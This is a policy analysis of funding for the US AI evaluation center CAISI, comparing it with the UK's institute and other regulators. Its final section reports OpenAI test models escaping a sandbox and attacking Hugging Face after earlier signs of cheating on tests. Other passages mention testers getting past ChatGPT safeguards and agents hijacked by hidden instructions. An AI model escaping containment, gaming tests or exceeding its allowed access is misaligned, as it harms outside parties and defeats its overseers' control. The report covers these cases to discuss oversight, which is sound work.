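At $27 million, CAISI would be about the size of IFP's limited center. Besides its core tests, it could do some basic research on AI in other countries, but according to IFP it would have little capacity to advise the intelligence agencies on what to collect or to help set up the proposed center for sharing information on AI threats. IFP also says the administration prepared its request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which greatly increased concern about cyber attacks. The $16 million is an estimate of what the administration wanted before those releases, and it may well ask for more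 in FY2028.

### With $75 million more

An increase of $75 million would bring CAISI's budget to slightly more than the $84 million that IFP estimates it needs for its full list of duties. Some employees could then maintain tests in several fields while others ran them, so a busy month of model releases would no longer stop work on new tests. The center could also analyze threat reports from companies and work closely with intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects.

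Testing would speed up less than one might expect from the budget. IFP assigns 39 people to monitoring and running tests, about enough for two thorough tests at once. Testing a third flagship model in the same month would mean borrowing staff from other teams. If the main goal is fast testing before release, Congress could fund a larger testing team and less of the diplomacy and work with industry.

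This increase wouldn't pay for everything. Setting up CAISI+, the version with its own secure computing that the Federation of American Scientists proposed, would take the entire $75 million a year for two to nearly four years. CAISI would still depend on other agencies for some classified work and on developers for access to closed models. The increase also wouldn't give it more power over what happens after a test. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the government's decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, although it appears to have tested at least one Anthropic model shortly beforehand.

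Congress would be wise to phase in an increase of this size. If CAISI added 34 people a year, the number in NIST's request, it would need nearly five years to fill about 160 positions. It could use contractors in the meantime, but it would need enough experienced staff to choose them and check their work.

### Whether the first millions do most

There is a good argument that early spending in a field has the largest effect. A useful biology test needs people who can understand the biology, build the test, run the model and interpret its answers. One person might have several of these skills, but probably not all of them. A team of four would cost about $1.8 million a year at IFP's rate. Without such a team, CAISI mostly has to rely on the developer's results. The team could check those results, and another four people would make the checks faster or more thorough.

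A very small increase may achieve almost nothing, because half a team can read other people's evaluations and attend meetings but may never finish a test of its own. The first $1 million in a new field could therefore be worth less than the second, because the second completes the team.

The argument applies less clearly to the next $5 million for CAISI. The center already has small teams in its main fields, so it has probably made some of the most valuable hires. Judging by NIST's targets, additional money would be about as productive as the existing budget. From FY2029, the $11 million base would produce five published reports a year, or $2.2 million per report, and the $16 million increase would produce seven more at $2.3 million each. But NIST was trying to justify an increase, and a count of reports doesn't measure their quality.

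IFP argues that CAISI could add many more people to work on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack before returns started to fall, because both are still open research. A standard set of multiple-choice questions probably needs only a few people.

### One year of money or several

An increase that lasts several years buys more than the same total spent in one year. Suppose Congress could give CAISI either $15 million once or $5 million a year for three years. With the one-time sum, the center could fill 33 positions for a year, but hiring delays would reduce the staff time to about 25 person-years. With $5 million a year, it could fill 11 positions for three years and get about 30 person-years, because it would go through the hiring delay only once. Those employees would also be more experienced by the second and third years and would still be there to run the tests they had built.

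Temporary money also makes recruitment harder, since CAISI can't promise someone a permanent job if it may not be able to pay them next year. Temporary money works better for projects with a clear end, such as a laboratory trial, a question set or a batch of human baselines, though someone still has to maintain the test and run it on new models.

NIST can spread a one-time increase over several years because its research money doesn't expire. But a large unspent balance could lead Congress to provide less the next year, and the center still wouldn't know whether the funding would continue. If Congress wants more evaluation capacity, it should probably prefer a smaller increase that it expects to repeat.

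### The risk of spreading it too thinly

A skeptic might reasonably say that a few million dollars would mostly produce more reports. An equal split of $5 million among the 17 recommendations that name CAISI in the AI Action Plan would provide about $294,000 for each, less than the cost of one employee. Nobody would split it equally, but officials or companies want to see progress on each duty, and it is easier to publish some guidance on every subject than to build a difficult test in one.

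Anthropic's original list had the same weakness. Cataloging evaluations, writing disclosure standards and working with allies could easily have kept all 22 new employees busy without anyone testing a model. NIST's FY2027 target doesn't prevent this either, because a short report based on public benchmarks and a long investigation each count as one report.

This is a good reason to tie a small increase to a specific task, but a weak reason to refuse one. For example, Congress could provide $5 million to keep a biology test up to date and run it on every major American and Chinese model, and ask how many models were tested and how long each test took. Classified results could go to the committees in private. Reports and standards are also worth paying for, particularly if Congress agrees with Kratsios that they should be CAISI's main job, but they would add little to what the government knows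 about the latest models.

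## How the funding compares with other evaluators

UK AISI is the obvious comparison for CAISI's budget because it tests many of the same models. Its funding is almost six times CAISI's according to one news report, and about eight times according to others. A careless reader of another report could mistakenly conclude that it is 48 times.

A fair comparison uses annual amounts for the same period, at a stated exchange rate, and distinguishes planned spending from actual spending. It is harder to allow for differences in what each body does with its money and what it gets for free.

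### What the UK institute receives

Until mid-2026, UK AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the institute's allocation in its research budget. DSIT gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (April to March). A later plan (DSIT, 2025) lists £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. According to a note in the plan, the money is meant to "maintain current operations", but it amounts to a 9% cut followed by three years with no allowance for inflation.

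DSIT says these amounts are a guide and may not match final spending, because it can move money between programs and years. They are also research allocations, so any administrative costs the department paid from another budget would be extra.

As with CAISI, the law is little help in confirming the figure. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which explains the spending the department asked Parliament to approve, puts AI in the same category as broadband and two regulators. Funding may be harder to trace over the next few years because Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT in July 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, UK AISI is moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

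In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI but didn't say over how many years. If the money covers the three years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget would rise to about £100 million. The announcement also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which shouldn't be added to the institute's budget because the lab will use AI to detect biological threats, not test frontier models.

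The 48-fold figure comes from misreading a total as an annual budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says £360 million of government money (about $480 million) backs the institute, and that CAISI will receive about $10 million "this year". The article doesn't say which years the £360 million covers, but it can't be one year's funding, because DSIT's allocations for the five years to 2029/30 add up to only £306 million.

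### Six times or eight times

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound in October. At that rate, the UK budget was about $89 million in 2025/26 and is about $80 million in 2026/27, before any of the new money. The table divides these amounts by the various figures for CAISI.

| UK budget | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $11 million | CAISI at $15 million | CAISI at $27 million |
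|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.9 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Transformer reported that UK AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding, counting the Technology Modernization Fund loan that brought CAISI's total to $15 million. It didn't state the British figure, but £66 million fits. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News put CAISI's funding at $10 million, or about one-eighth of the British budget, which fits £60 million. The ratios differ because only Transformer counted the loan, and probably also because the two reports used figures from different years.

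UK funding is better described as six times CAISI's in FY2026, when CAISI still had the loan. That year overlapped with six months of each of two British fiscal years, so the matching UK figure is about £63 million, or 5.6 times CAISI's $15 million. Eight times is the better description for the period since October 2026, because CAISI no longer has the loan.

The ratio of UK to US funding will probably grow. If the UK budget reaches £100 million a year, it would be about 13 times CAISI's $10 million. Even if Congress approved the full $27 million, the UK would have five times as much, which is close to the FY2026 ratio. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) still gave the one-eighth figure on 30 November, five weeks after the Treasury's announcement.

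### Staff, pay and grants

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, so The New York Times' count of roughly 100 employees probably leaves some people out. Transformer reported that the institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, which would put CAISI at around 30 people. On these rough numbers, UK AISI has nearly twice as much money per employee as CAISI.

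Higher pay doesn't seem to be the reason. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's staff, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. That is almost the same as the $195,200 IFP assumed for a technical employee at CAISI, and the federal limit on total pay is higher. Some of UK AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

At IFP's figure of $351,000 for the full cost of each employee, 100 technical staff would cost about $35 million, leaving more than $50 million of the 2025/26 budget for support staff, computing, contracts and grants.

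UK AISI's grants affect the comparison because they pay for work outside the institute, much of which isn't measurement. UK AISI says it can mobilize more than £15 million in grants. Its Challenge Fund offers £5 million in awards of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Another program, the Alignment Project, funds research on getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. It had chosen 60 projects by February 2026, when UK AISI put its total funding at £27 million. Partners provide some of that money, so subtracting the full amount from the institute's budget would understate what is left for its own work.

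Even if the whole £15 million had come out of the 2025/26 budget, the institute would have had £51 million (about $68 million) for everything else, which is 6.8 times CAISI's $10 million instead of 8.9. The actual reduction in the ratio is probably smaller, since grants like these usually run for several years and CAISI also spends some of its money on outside work.

### Help that doesn't appear in the budget

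UK AISI's budget understates its resources because it also has free priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion. It shares these with other researchers, so adding the full £1.5 billion to its budget would greatly overstate its funding. The $5.7 million a year that IFP's equipped version of CAISI would spend on computing is probably a better guide to what the access is worth.

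The institute can't do all of its computing on the public computers. They are useful for running open-weight models and for research that involves training models. Closed models normally have to be tested on the developer's own systems, so the cost depends on whether the developer charges or provides credits. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits, twice the government's own investment. An evaluator that relied on such credits would appear to spend little, but the companies it tested could withdraw them.

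Both countries also use people and facilities that other agencies pay for. UK AISI draws some of its employees from the intelligence agencies and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks. CAISI gets similar help through the TRAINS taskforce. Neither government publishes what this help is worth. The largest unknown is the NSA's classified work, which is left out of a comparison between CAISI and UK AISI.

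These corrections could easily change the ratio by a point or two, but they seem very unlikely to close a sixfold or eightfold gap.

### The European Union and the smaller institutes

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the European Commission's AI Office has legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access, including to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

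The EU AI Office's funding is harder to compare. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they covered all EU policy on AI, from support for European companies to guidance on the AI Act, and only some of them worked on the safety of frontier models. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for €9.08 million of outside technical help with risks such as cyber attack, biological weapons and loss of human control. That is roughly one year of CAISI's budget, but it is a single set of contracts. Because the Commission buys much of its testing expertise, counting only its own evaluators would understate its capacity.

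Other countries with institutes include Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, according to The New York Times. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, and part of the work goes through a research charity and the National Research Council. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general. Because that funding predates the center's AI safety role, it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on testing frontier models.

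Private evaluators do some of the same work with donated money. METR raised about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a program that collects large gifts from philanthropists. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Its job is much narrower than CAISI's because it doesn't represent a country in standards bodies or advise other agencies, so it can spend most of its money measuring what models can do.

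| Body | Period | Funding | Staff | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | FY2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About 30, implied by Transformer's ratio | Testing, standards, work with industry |
| UK AISI | 2025/26 | £66 million ($89 million) | More than 100 technical staff | Testing, research on solutions, grants |
| UK AISI | 2026/27 | £60 million ($80 million), before the new £120 million | More than 100 technical staff | The same |
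| EU AI Office | 2025 | €9.08 million in one set of evaluation contracts; staff paid separately | More than 125 | All EU AI policy, including enforcement |
| Canada's institute | Five years from 2024 | C$50 million | – | Mostly research |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | From 2022 | S$50 million | – | Trustworthy technology, including AI safety |
| METR | Raised in 2024 | $17 million | – | Measuring capabilities and risks |

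Only the rows for CAISI and UK AISI are comparable enough for a ratio to mean much. The other rows suggest that CAISI's budget is fairly normal for a small national institute and that the UK's is the exception. But Canada and Singapore don't host the companies that build most frontier models, and their governments can reasonably rely on tests done elsewhere.

The United States could also rely partly on the British. The two countries' AI centers have an agreement to share research and testing, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the Prime Minister is opening up UK AISI's expertise to other countries. This would save money on duplicate tests, but it would make the United States dependent on a foreign government for information about American companies. The UK also can't test for weaknesses in American classified systems.

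### The $850 million calculation

IFP argues that even its $84 million version of CAISI would be modest. It says that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as the UK does, the US would spend $850 million a year.

IFP doesn't show how it got $850 million, and the figure is hard to reproduce. Scaling up from £66 million ($89 million) gives that result only if the American budget is about 9.6 times the British one. Federal spending is around $7 trillion a year and total UK public spending is around £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion), so the ratio is about four, which would give roughly $360 million. IFP may have used a UK budget of about £540 billion, which would produce its figure and is close to the day-to-day spending of government departments alone. If so, it left out most British spending on pensions, benefits and debt interest while counting the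 American equivalents.

Even $360 million would be a poor target. Testing GPT-6 Astra takes about the same number of engineers and attempts in Washington as in London, and both governments face the same list of new models. The United States has a far larger budget because it pays pensions to more people and has a much larger military, neither of which makes a cyber test more expensive. On the earlier estimates, thorough testing of 26 models a year, including new tests, would cost $29 million, so CAISI could do that 29 times with $850 million.

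The United States has good reasons to spend more than the UK on measuring frontier AI. A bigger country has more to lose from a dangerous model and should therefore be willing to pay more to understand it, which is the best argument for comparing funding as a share of national budgets. The United States also hosts most of the leading developers and may want classified facilities that the UK doesn't need. But how much more it should spend depends on the cost of the specific duties these reasons justify, and there is no reason to expect the total to match the ratio of the two countries' budgets.

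The UK's actual spending is a more useful benchmark than its share. IFP's $84 million is about £63 million, almost the same as UK AISI's budget over the past two years. This makes IFP's estimate look realistic for a center with a wide range of duties, but the two figures aren't independent, because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as one of its guides. The match also doesn't prove that £60 million is enough, and the British government evidently decided that it wasn't.

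### What the UK's larger budget has bought

Output counts can't show whether CAISI or UK AISI got more for its budget. CAISI's count is higher, at more than 40 evaluations on a fraction of the money, while UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). But one model can go through several evaluations, and neither total indicates how thorough the testing was.

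UK AISI has published more kinds of work than CAISI. In 2025 and 2026 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and the research on token limits and network attacks behind many of the prices used earlier. It also maintains Inspect, free evaluation software used by other organizations. CAISI benefits too, since anyone can build on Inspect.

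The institute can also work quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. Working this fast depends on having tests ready and enough people free to run them, which funding helps provide.

The most direct evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI but none by CAISI. However, this comparison rests on very few documents, the companies decide what goes into them, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. CAISI tested at least one of Anthropic's models, so a missing credit doesn't mean it did no work.

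Access to models explains less of the gap than one might think. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organizations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But CAISI has tested unreleased models too. UK AISI's access also has limits. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the top models are trained. Perhaps the companies share some of their methods but withhold the most valuable details.

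The legal mandate explains even less, because neither center can force a developer to do anything. UK AISI's advantage is its position inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that Burnham quoted the letter's main conclusion to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement. CAISI's technical staff are also well regarded, but they have had far less influence in Washington.

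If CAISI's budget matched that of its British counterpart, it would therefore probably run more tests, get results faster and do more research on how to test. The extra money would do much less to make the White House listen to the findings, and it would not give CAISI the AI Office's power to demand a model from a company that refused to share it.

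## Should the budget grow with the industry it measures?

CAISI's budget could also be judged against the size of the AI industry. On this view, if companies earn twice as much from AI, or twice as many people use it, the government should spend twice as much on measuring it.

The argument has three premises. Harm grows with use, because a fault in a popular system affects more people. Developers know more about their systems than governments do. And no company has a good commercial reason to pay for measurements that benefit everyone, including its competitors, so the public has to pay for them.

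### Where the argument comes from

All three premises appear, at least in outline, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments because governments lacked detailed and timely information about it. They expected the stakes to rise as companies deployed more systems. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the information gap would widen and companies would pay for measurement that suited "narrow commercial interests".

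Their best example of a public benefit is NIST's testing of facial recognition. In 2019 NIST compared more than a hundred systems and found that many performed significantly better for some demographic groups than for others. Gender Shades, a well-known academic study of the same problem, had already built on an earlier NIST dataset, and IBM updated its product in response to the study. A single vendor is very unlikely to pay to test a hundred products and then give away the results.

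But Whittlestone and Clark suggested starting with small pilot projects, with outside researchers doing some of the work. They also expected officials to test only what an ordinary customer could buy, without special access to companies' internal information. That expectation is now outdated, since much of CAISI's most useful work involves models not yet on sale.

Later statements mostly address one premise each. In 2023 Anthropic complained that NIST's AI funding had stagnated despite the "widespread adoption of AI systems", but it asked for a fixed $15 million. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew the model existed. At a minimum, it proposes requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, their incidents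 and their stocks of hardware, and protecting employees who speak up. Most of these measures depend more on legislation than on a bigger laboratory.

Obernolte told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", and the draft of his broader AI bill would authorize that amount. The House Science Committee approved only $20 million, but according to Transformer that was the most it could approve, because House rules hold such bills to a ceiling set by the appropriators. The committee's figure is therefore poor evidence of what its members think CAISI needs.

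Developers also want a stronger center. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says the work needs expertise, resources and access that no state can fully match. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that OpenAI defines safety narrowly, as protection from catastrophes. She calls this definition defensible but "convenient", because it shifts the burden from developers to the government.

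These proposals support more public capacity, but they don't call for a budget that grows in proportion to the industry. Anthropic named a fixed sum, and Obernolte estimated what the center needs to do its job.

### CAISI's budget as a share of the industry

Round figures are enough for this comparison because the gaps are so large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $700 billion in capital spending for 2026. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue at an annual rate of about $100 billion, according to press reports. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

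| CAISI's annual budget | Share of the four companies' capital spending | Share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | Per weekly ChatGPT user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million (FY2026 maximum) | 0.0014% | 0.010% | 1.3 cents |
| $27 million (FY2027 request) | 0.0039% | 0.027% | 3.4 cents |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped center) | 0.012% | 0.084% | 10.5 cents |

The first ratio is the most dramatic but probably the least useful. The four companies spend the money on buildings and chips that last for years, and many of those chips run ordinary cloud services. A government can also test a model without building the data center that runs it.

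CAISI may still need some secure computers of its own, and here a comparison with industry is more helpful. Mahmood describes how the military command for the Middle East, short of computing for classified AI work, bought 28 advanced Nvidia chips in 2025. Its chief data officer said he knew of no other part of the Defense Department with that much capacity on classified networks. Commercial data centers routinely had tens or hundreds of thousands of the same chips. An evaluator needs far fewer, but 28 is well below the 128 that the Federation of American Scientists suggested as a minimum for its proposed center. This shortfall is a better argument for funding than the $700 billion is, because CAISI might need secure computers and couldn't easily borrow them.

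Revenue is closer to actual use, but it also depends on prices. If competition halved the price of AI and people used twice as much of it, revenue would stay the same but more could go wrong. Revenue also excludes most use of open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that CAISI tests.

Counting users has the opposite problem, because it gives everyone equal weight. A student who asks for help with an essay counts as much as a company that gives an AI agent access to its payment system. Many of those 800 million people also live outside the United States. And the most serious risks may depend little on the number of users, since a single capable group could misuse a model to make a biological weapon.

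Budget per developer is more informative than a figure like 0.0014%, because it shows roughly what work CAISI would have to leave out. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so CAISI has about $2 million a year for each, assuming it spends nothing on testing Chinese models or writing standards. On the earlier estimates, that would pay for two thorough tests of each lab's models, with nothing left to build new tests.

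### What makes measurement more expensive

The cost of an evaluation depends mainly on how many models there are, how many kinds of risk the evaluator covers, and how long the test tasks take. None of these necessarily rises with the industry's revenue. A pollster needs about the same number of interviews in a country of 300 million people as in one of 10 million, and testing whether a model can write a computer exploit costs the same whether a thousand companies use the model or a million.

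The selective testing program priced earlier, which covers 26 models a year and tests six of them thoroughly, cost $15.0 million. If the industry's revenue rose tenfold over several years and the budget grew in proportion, the program would cost $150 million. The table below instead adds the work that such growth might plausibly create.

| Change | Added annual cost |
|---|---:|
| Thorough tests for 12 models instead of six | $4.2 million |
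| One new risk area | $5.0 million |
| Ten people to study deployed agents and incidents | $4.6 million |
| Computing costs per model triple | $5.4 million |
| **Total increase** | **$19.2 million** |

The program would cost about $34 million, a little over twice as much as before. One could easily argue for two new risk areas or 30 people instead of ten, but reaching $150 million would take very generous assumptions.

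This estimate is weakest for deployed agents, because wider use does create new work. A model that answers questions safely may behave differently when a hospital connects it to patient records. Mahmood describes attackers taking over agents with instructions hidden in emails, documents and web pages. The risk depends on what the agent can read and do, so testing the model alone isn't enough. An evaluator covering hospitals, banks and power companies would need at least some separate tests for each.

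Companies also keep changing their systems after release, so Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments need to monitor systems continually instead of checking them once. Incidents probably increase with use, and somebody has to investigate them. A budget that rises with deployment is sensible for this part of the work. It needn't rise at the same rate, because a hundred banks that use similar agents will have many of the same weaknesses.

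Tying CAISI's budget to the industry's size would also make it unstable. If AI companies' revenue collapsed, the center would lose funding even though the companies' models were just as capable, and perhaps as the companies were cutting their own safety teams. Congress would do better to review the number of models, the list of risks and the incident reports each year, and fund the work they require.

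### What safety agencies spend on cars, drugs, aircraft and reactors

The road safety agency that ABC News contrasted with CAISI also has a far larger budget, as do the regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. The amounts compared below are rounded and date from around 2024 and 2025, so they show only orders of magnitude.

| Body | Annual budget | Industry measure | Budget as a share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
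| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | $1.3 billion | New vehicle sales, $800 billion | 0.16% |
| NHTSA's vehicle safety programs alone | $0.2 billion | The same | 0.025% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), human drugs program | $2.3 billion | Prescription drug sales, $500 billion | 0.5% |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), aviation safety office | $1.8 billion | US airlines' revenue, $250 billion | 0.7% |
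| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $0.95 billion | Nuclear electricity, $40 billion | 2.4% |
| CAISI | $0.01 billion | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, $100 billion | 0.01% |

CAISI has the smallest share by a wide margin on almost any reading. But the other agencies' shares differ by a factor of nearly 100, so there is no normal share for CAISI to aim at. CAISI would get $25 million a year at the vehicle safety share and $2.4 billion at the nuclear share, which is more than it could spend well.

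Comparisons between agencies also depend on which parts of their budgets are counted. More than half of NHTSA's budget goes to states as grants for things like campaigns against drunk driving. The FAA's total budget of over $20 billion is a poor comparison for CAISI's $10 million because most of it pays for running air traffic control.

The agencies near the top of the range cost more, largely because they issue licenses. The FDA has to review the evidence for each drug application, inspect factories, record the reasons for its decision and defend them if a company sues. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear plants. Its budget comes to roughly $10 million for each of the country's 94 or so power reactors, which is as much as CAISI's entire budget, although the NRC also oversees radioactive materials in hospitals and industry. Companies pay much of the cost of both drug and nuclear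 regulation through fees.

A measurement office can choose which products to test and publish uncertain results. NHTSA is closer to this model because carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency tests a sample. It still costs more than CAISI, partly because it has to write binding rules and can order recalls.

Congress is now considering arrangements that fall between the two. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the proposed bargain as government-funded testing instead of government licensing. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline.

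Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", which makes the budget unusually important. If CAISI had too few people, developers would satisfy the law by waiting for the deadline, and a company that disliked the tests would benefit from an underfunded center.

Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposes testing based on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. If developers had to wait for a pass, slow testing would cost them money, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for a larger CAISI. But a CAISI with that power would also need lawyers, hearings and an appeals process, so its budget should be closer to the FDA's or the FAA's than to the estimates for a testing center.

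### Whether someone else should do the testing

Some opponents of a larger CAISI think the companies can handle the testing themselves. When President Trump proposed a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". This view has some merit, since developers know their models best and already do most of the testing. Private evaluators add a check, and they can often hire faster and pay more than a federal agency.

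An AI company usually decides what outsiders may examine. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the attack. Their report ran to 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. The seven-day window would have excluded most of that history.

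A public evaluator can have this problem too, because CAISI also depends on voluntary access. But CAISI doesn't need the developer's next contract, and Congress could give it a right to information that no private firm will have. Khan also doubts that private assessors would be quicker, because the government would first have to create a system for certifying them. She thinks government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five labs to cover. Good private tests are still a reason to keep CAISI smaller than it would otherwise have to be, because it can check some of their results instead of repeating every test.

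A second view is that NIST should concentrate on standards. Kratsios said in January 2026 that the most important thing for CAISI was "to focus on what NIST is really good at". NIST has a long record in standards and hardly any in testing for dangerous capabilities, and standards cost less. But someone has to try a testing method on real models before it can become a good standard, and its faults tend to show up on the newest ones. Kratsios seems to have since moved toward the other view. In July, according to FedScoop, he told Obernolte that CAISI had to recruit talented people for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models", and that this "does require resources".

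Others would give the job to agencies with more national security experience. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department. One reason is that the Commerce Department exists to "create the conditions for economic growth", which could conflict with identifying faults in a successful American product. The Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

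This is a serious argument about where to put CAISI but a weak one about how much to spend, since an engineer costs about the same in either department. Moving the center would interrupt its work, and it might lose staff who didn't want to go. Security agencies would also classify more of the results. Khan warns that sharing classified knowledge for model testing would require clearances and interagency agreements that don't yet exist in usable form, and that this could be harder than gathering the intelligence. For now it seems better to pay for specialists from those agencies to work with CAISI than to move the center.

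### False assurance and tight budgets

A government test might also make people trust a model more than they should. *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks "often fail to capture important AI capabilities". Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. If CAISI reported that a model had passed its cyber and biology tests, many people would think the government had found it safe.

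There is a precedent in aviation. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the technical review to Boeing. The certificate gave airlines and passengers more confidence than that review justified, and 346 people died in two crashes.

CAISI can reduce this risk by publishing what it tested, for how long and with what access, and what it left out. It should also avoid the word "safe". Money helps if it pays for deeper tests, but it could make things worse if it pays for many shallow ones, because a long list of passed tests looks reassuring. More funding also wouldn't fix political pressure, and some critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings. I would therefore be wary of expanding any program that lets companies advertise a government pass, but these risks are not a reason to know less about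 the models.

The last objection is that there isn't enough money. Kratsios says that overall federal research funding is set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its FY2027 bill as a balance between competing priorities with "limited resources".

But Congress doesn't always accept the cuts a President requests. For FY2026 the administration wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 57% and NASA by 24%. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the final bill gave the foundation $8.8 billion, about 3% less than the year before, and cut NASA only slightly. CAISI's requested increase of $16 million is also small, at about 0.02% of the $81 billion in the Senate committee's bill and less than a three-hundredth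 of the $5 billion pledged for AI in research. The harder question is whether the money would come from NIST's other laboratories.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The event that Obernolte cited began as an evaluation. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it hadn't released could carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

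According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox around 9 July and began to break out. They moved through OpenAI's systems to the open internet and, between 11 and 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently in search of information about the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, and it announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte said the incident "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission".

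Even with a budget of $100 million, CAISI almost certainly wouldn't have detected the attack. It doesn't monitor developers' internal networks, and no federal rule required OpenAI to report on its internal models or on incidents involving them. OpenAI itself took more than a week to notice the attack, even though it had all its own logs.

It is less clear whether CAISI could have prevented the incident. If it had tested the unreleased model in June, it might have seen the model cheat on tests or probe the limits of its environment, and warned OpenAI. But OpenAI already had warnings and didn't act on them. The company's leaders might have taken a government warning more seriously, though CAISI had no power to make them stop. CAISI could also have published a standard for containing dangerous evaluations, but that would have helped only if OpenAI had followed it.

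The stronger case for funding is the work that follows an incident. Covino and colleagues want standard procedures for reporting incidents with internal models, and agencies able to receive, verify and assess the reports. They think this incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. In September OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If Congress agreed, someone would have to read the logs and question the engineers without letting the company choose the dates. The ten-person team priced above, at $4.6 million a year, would be a reasonable start.

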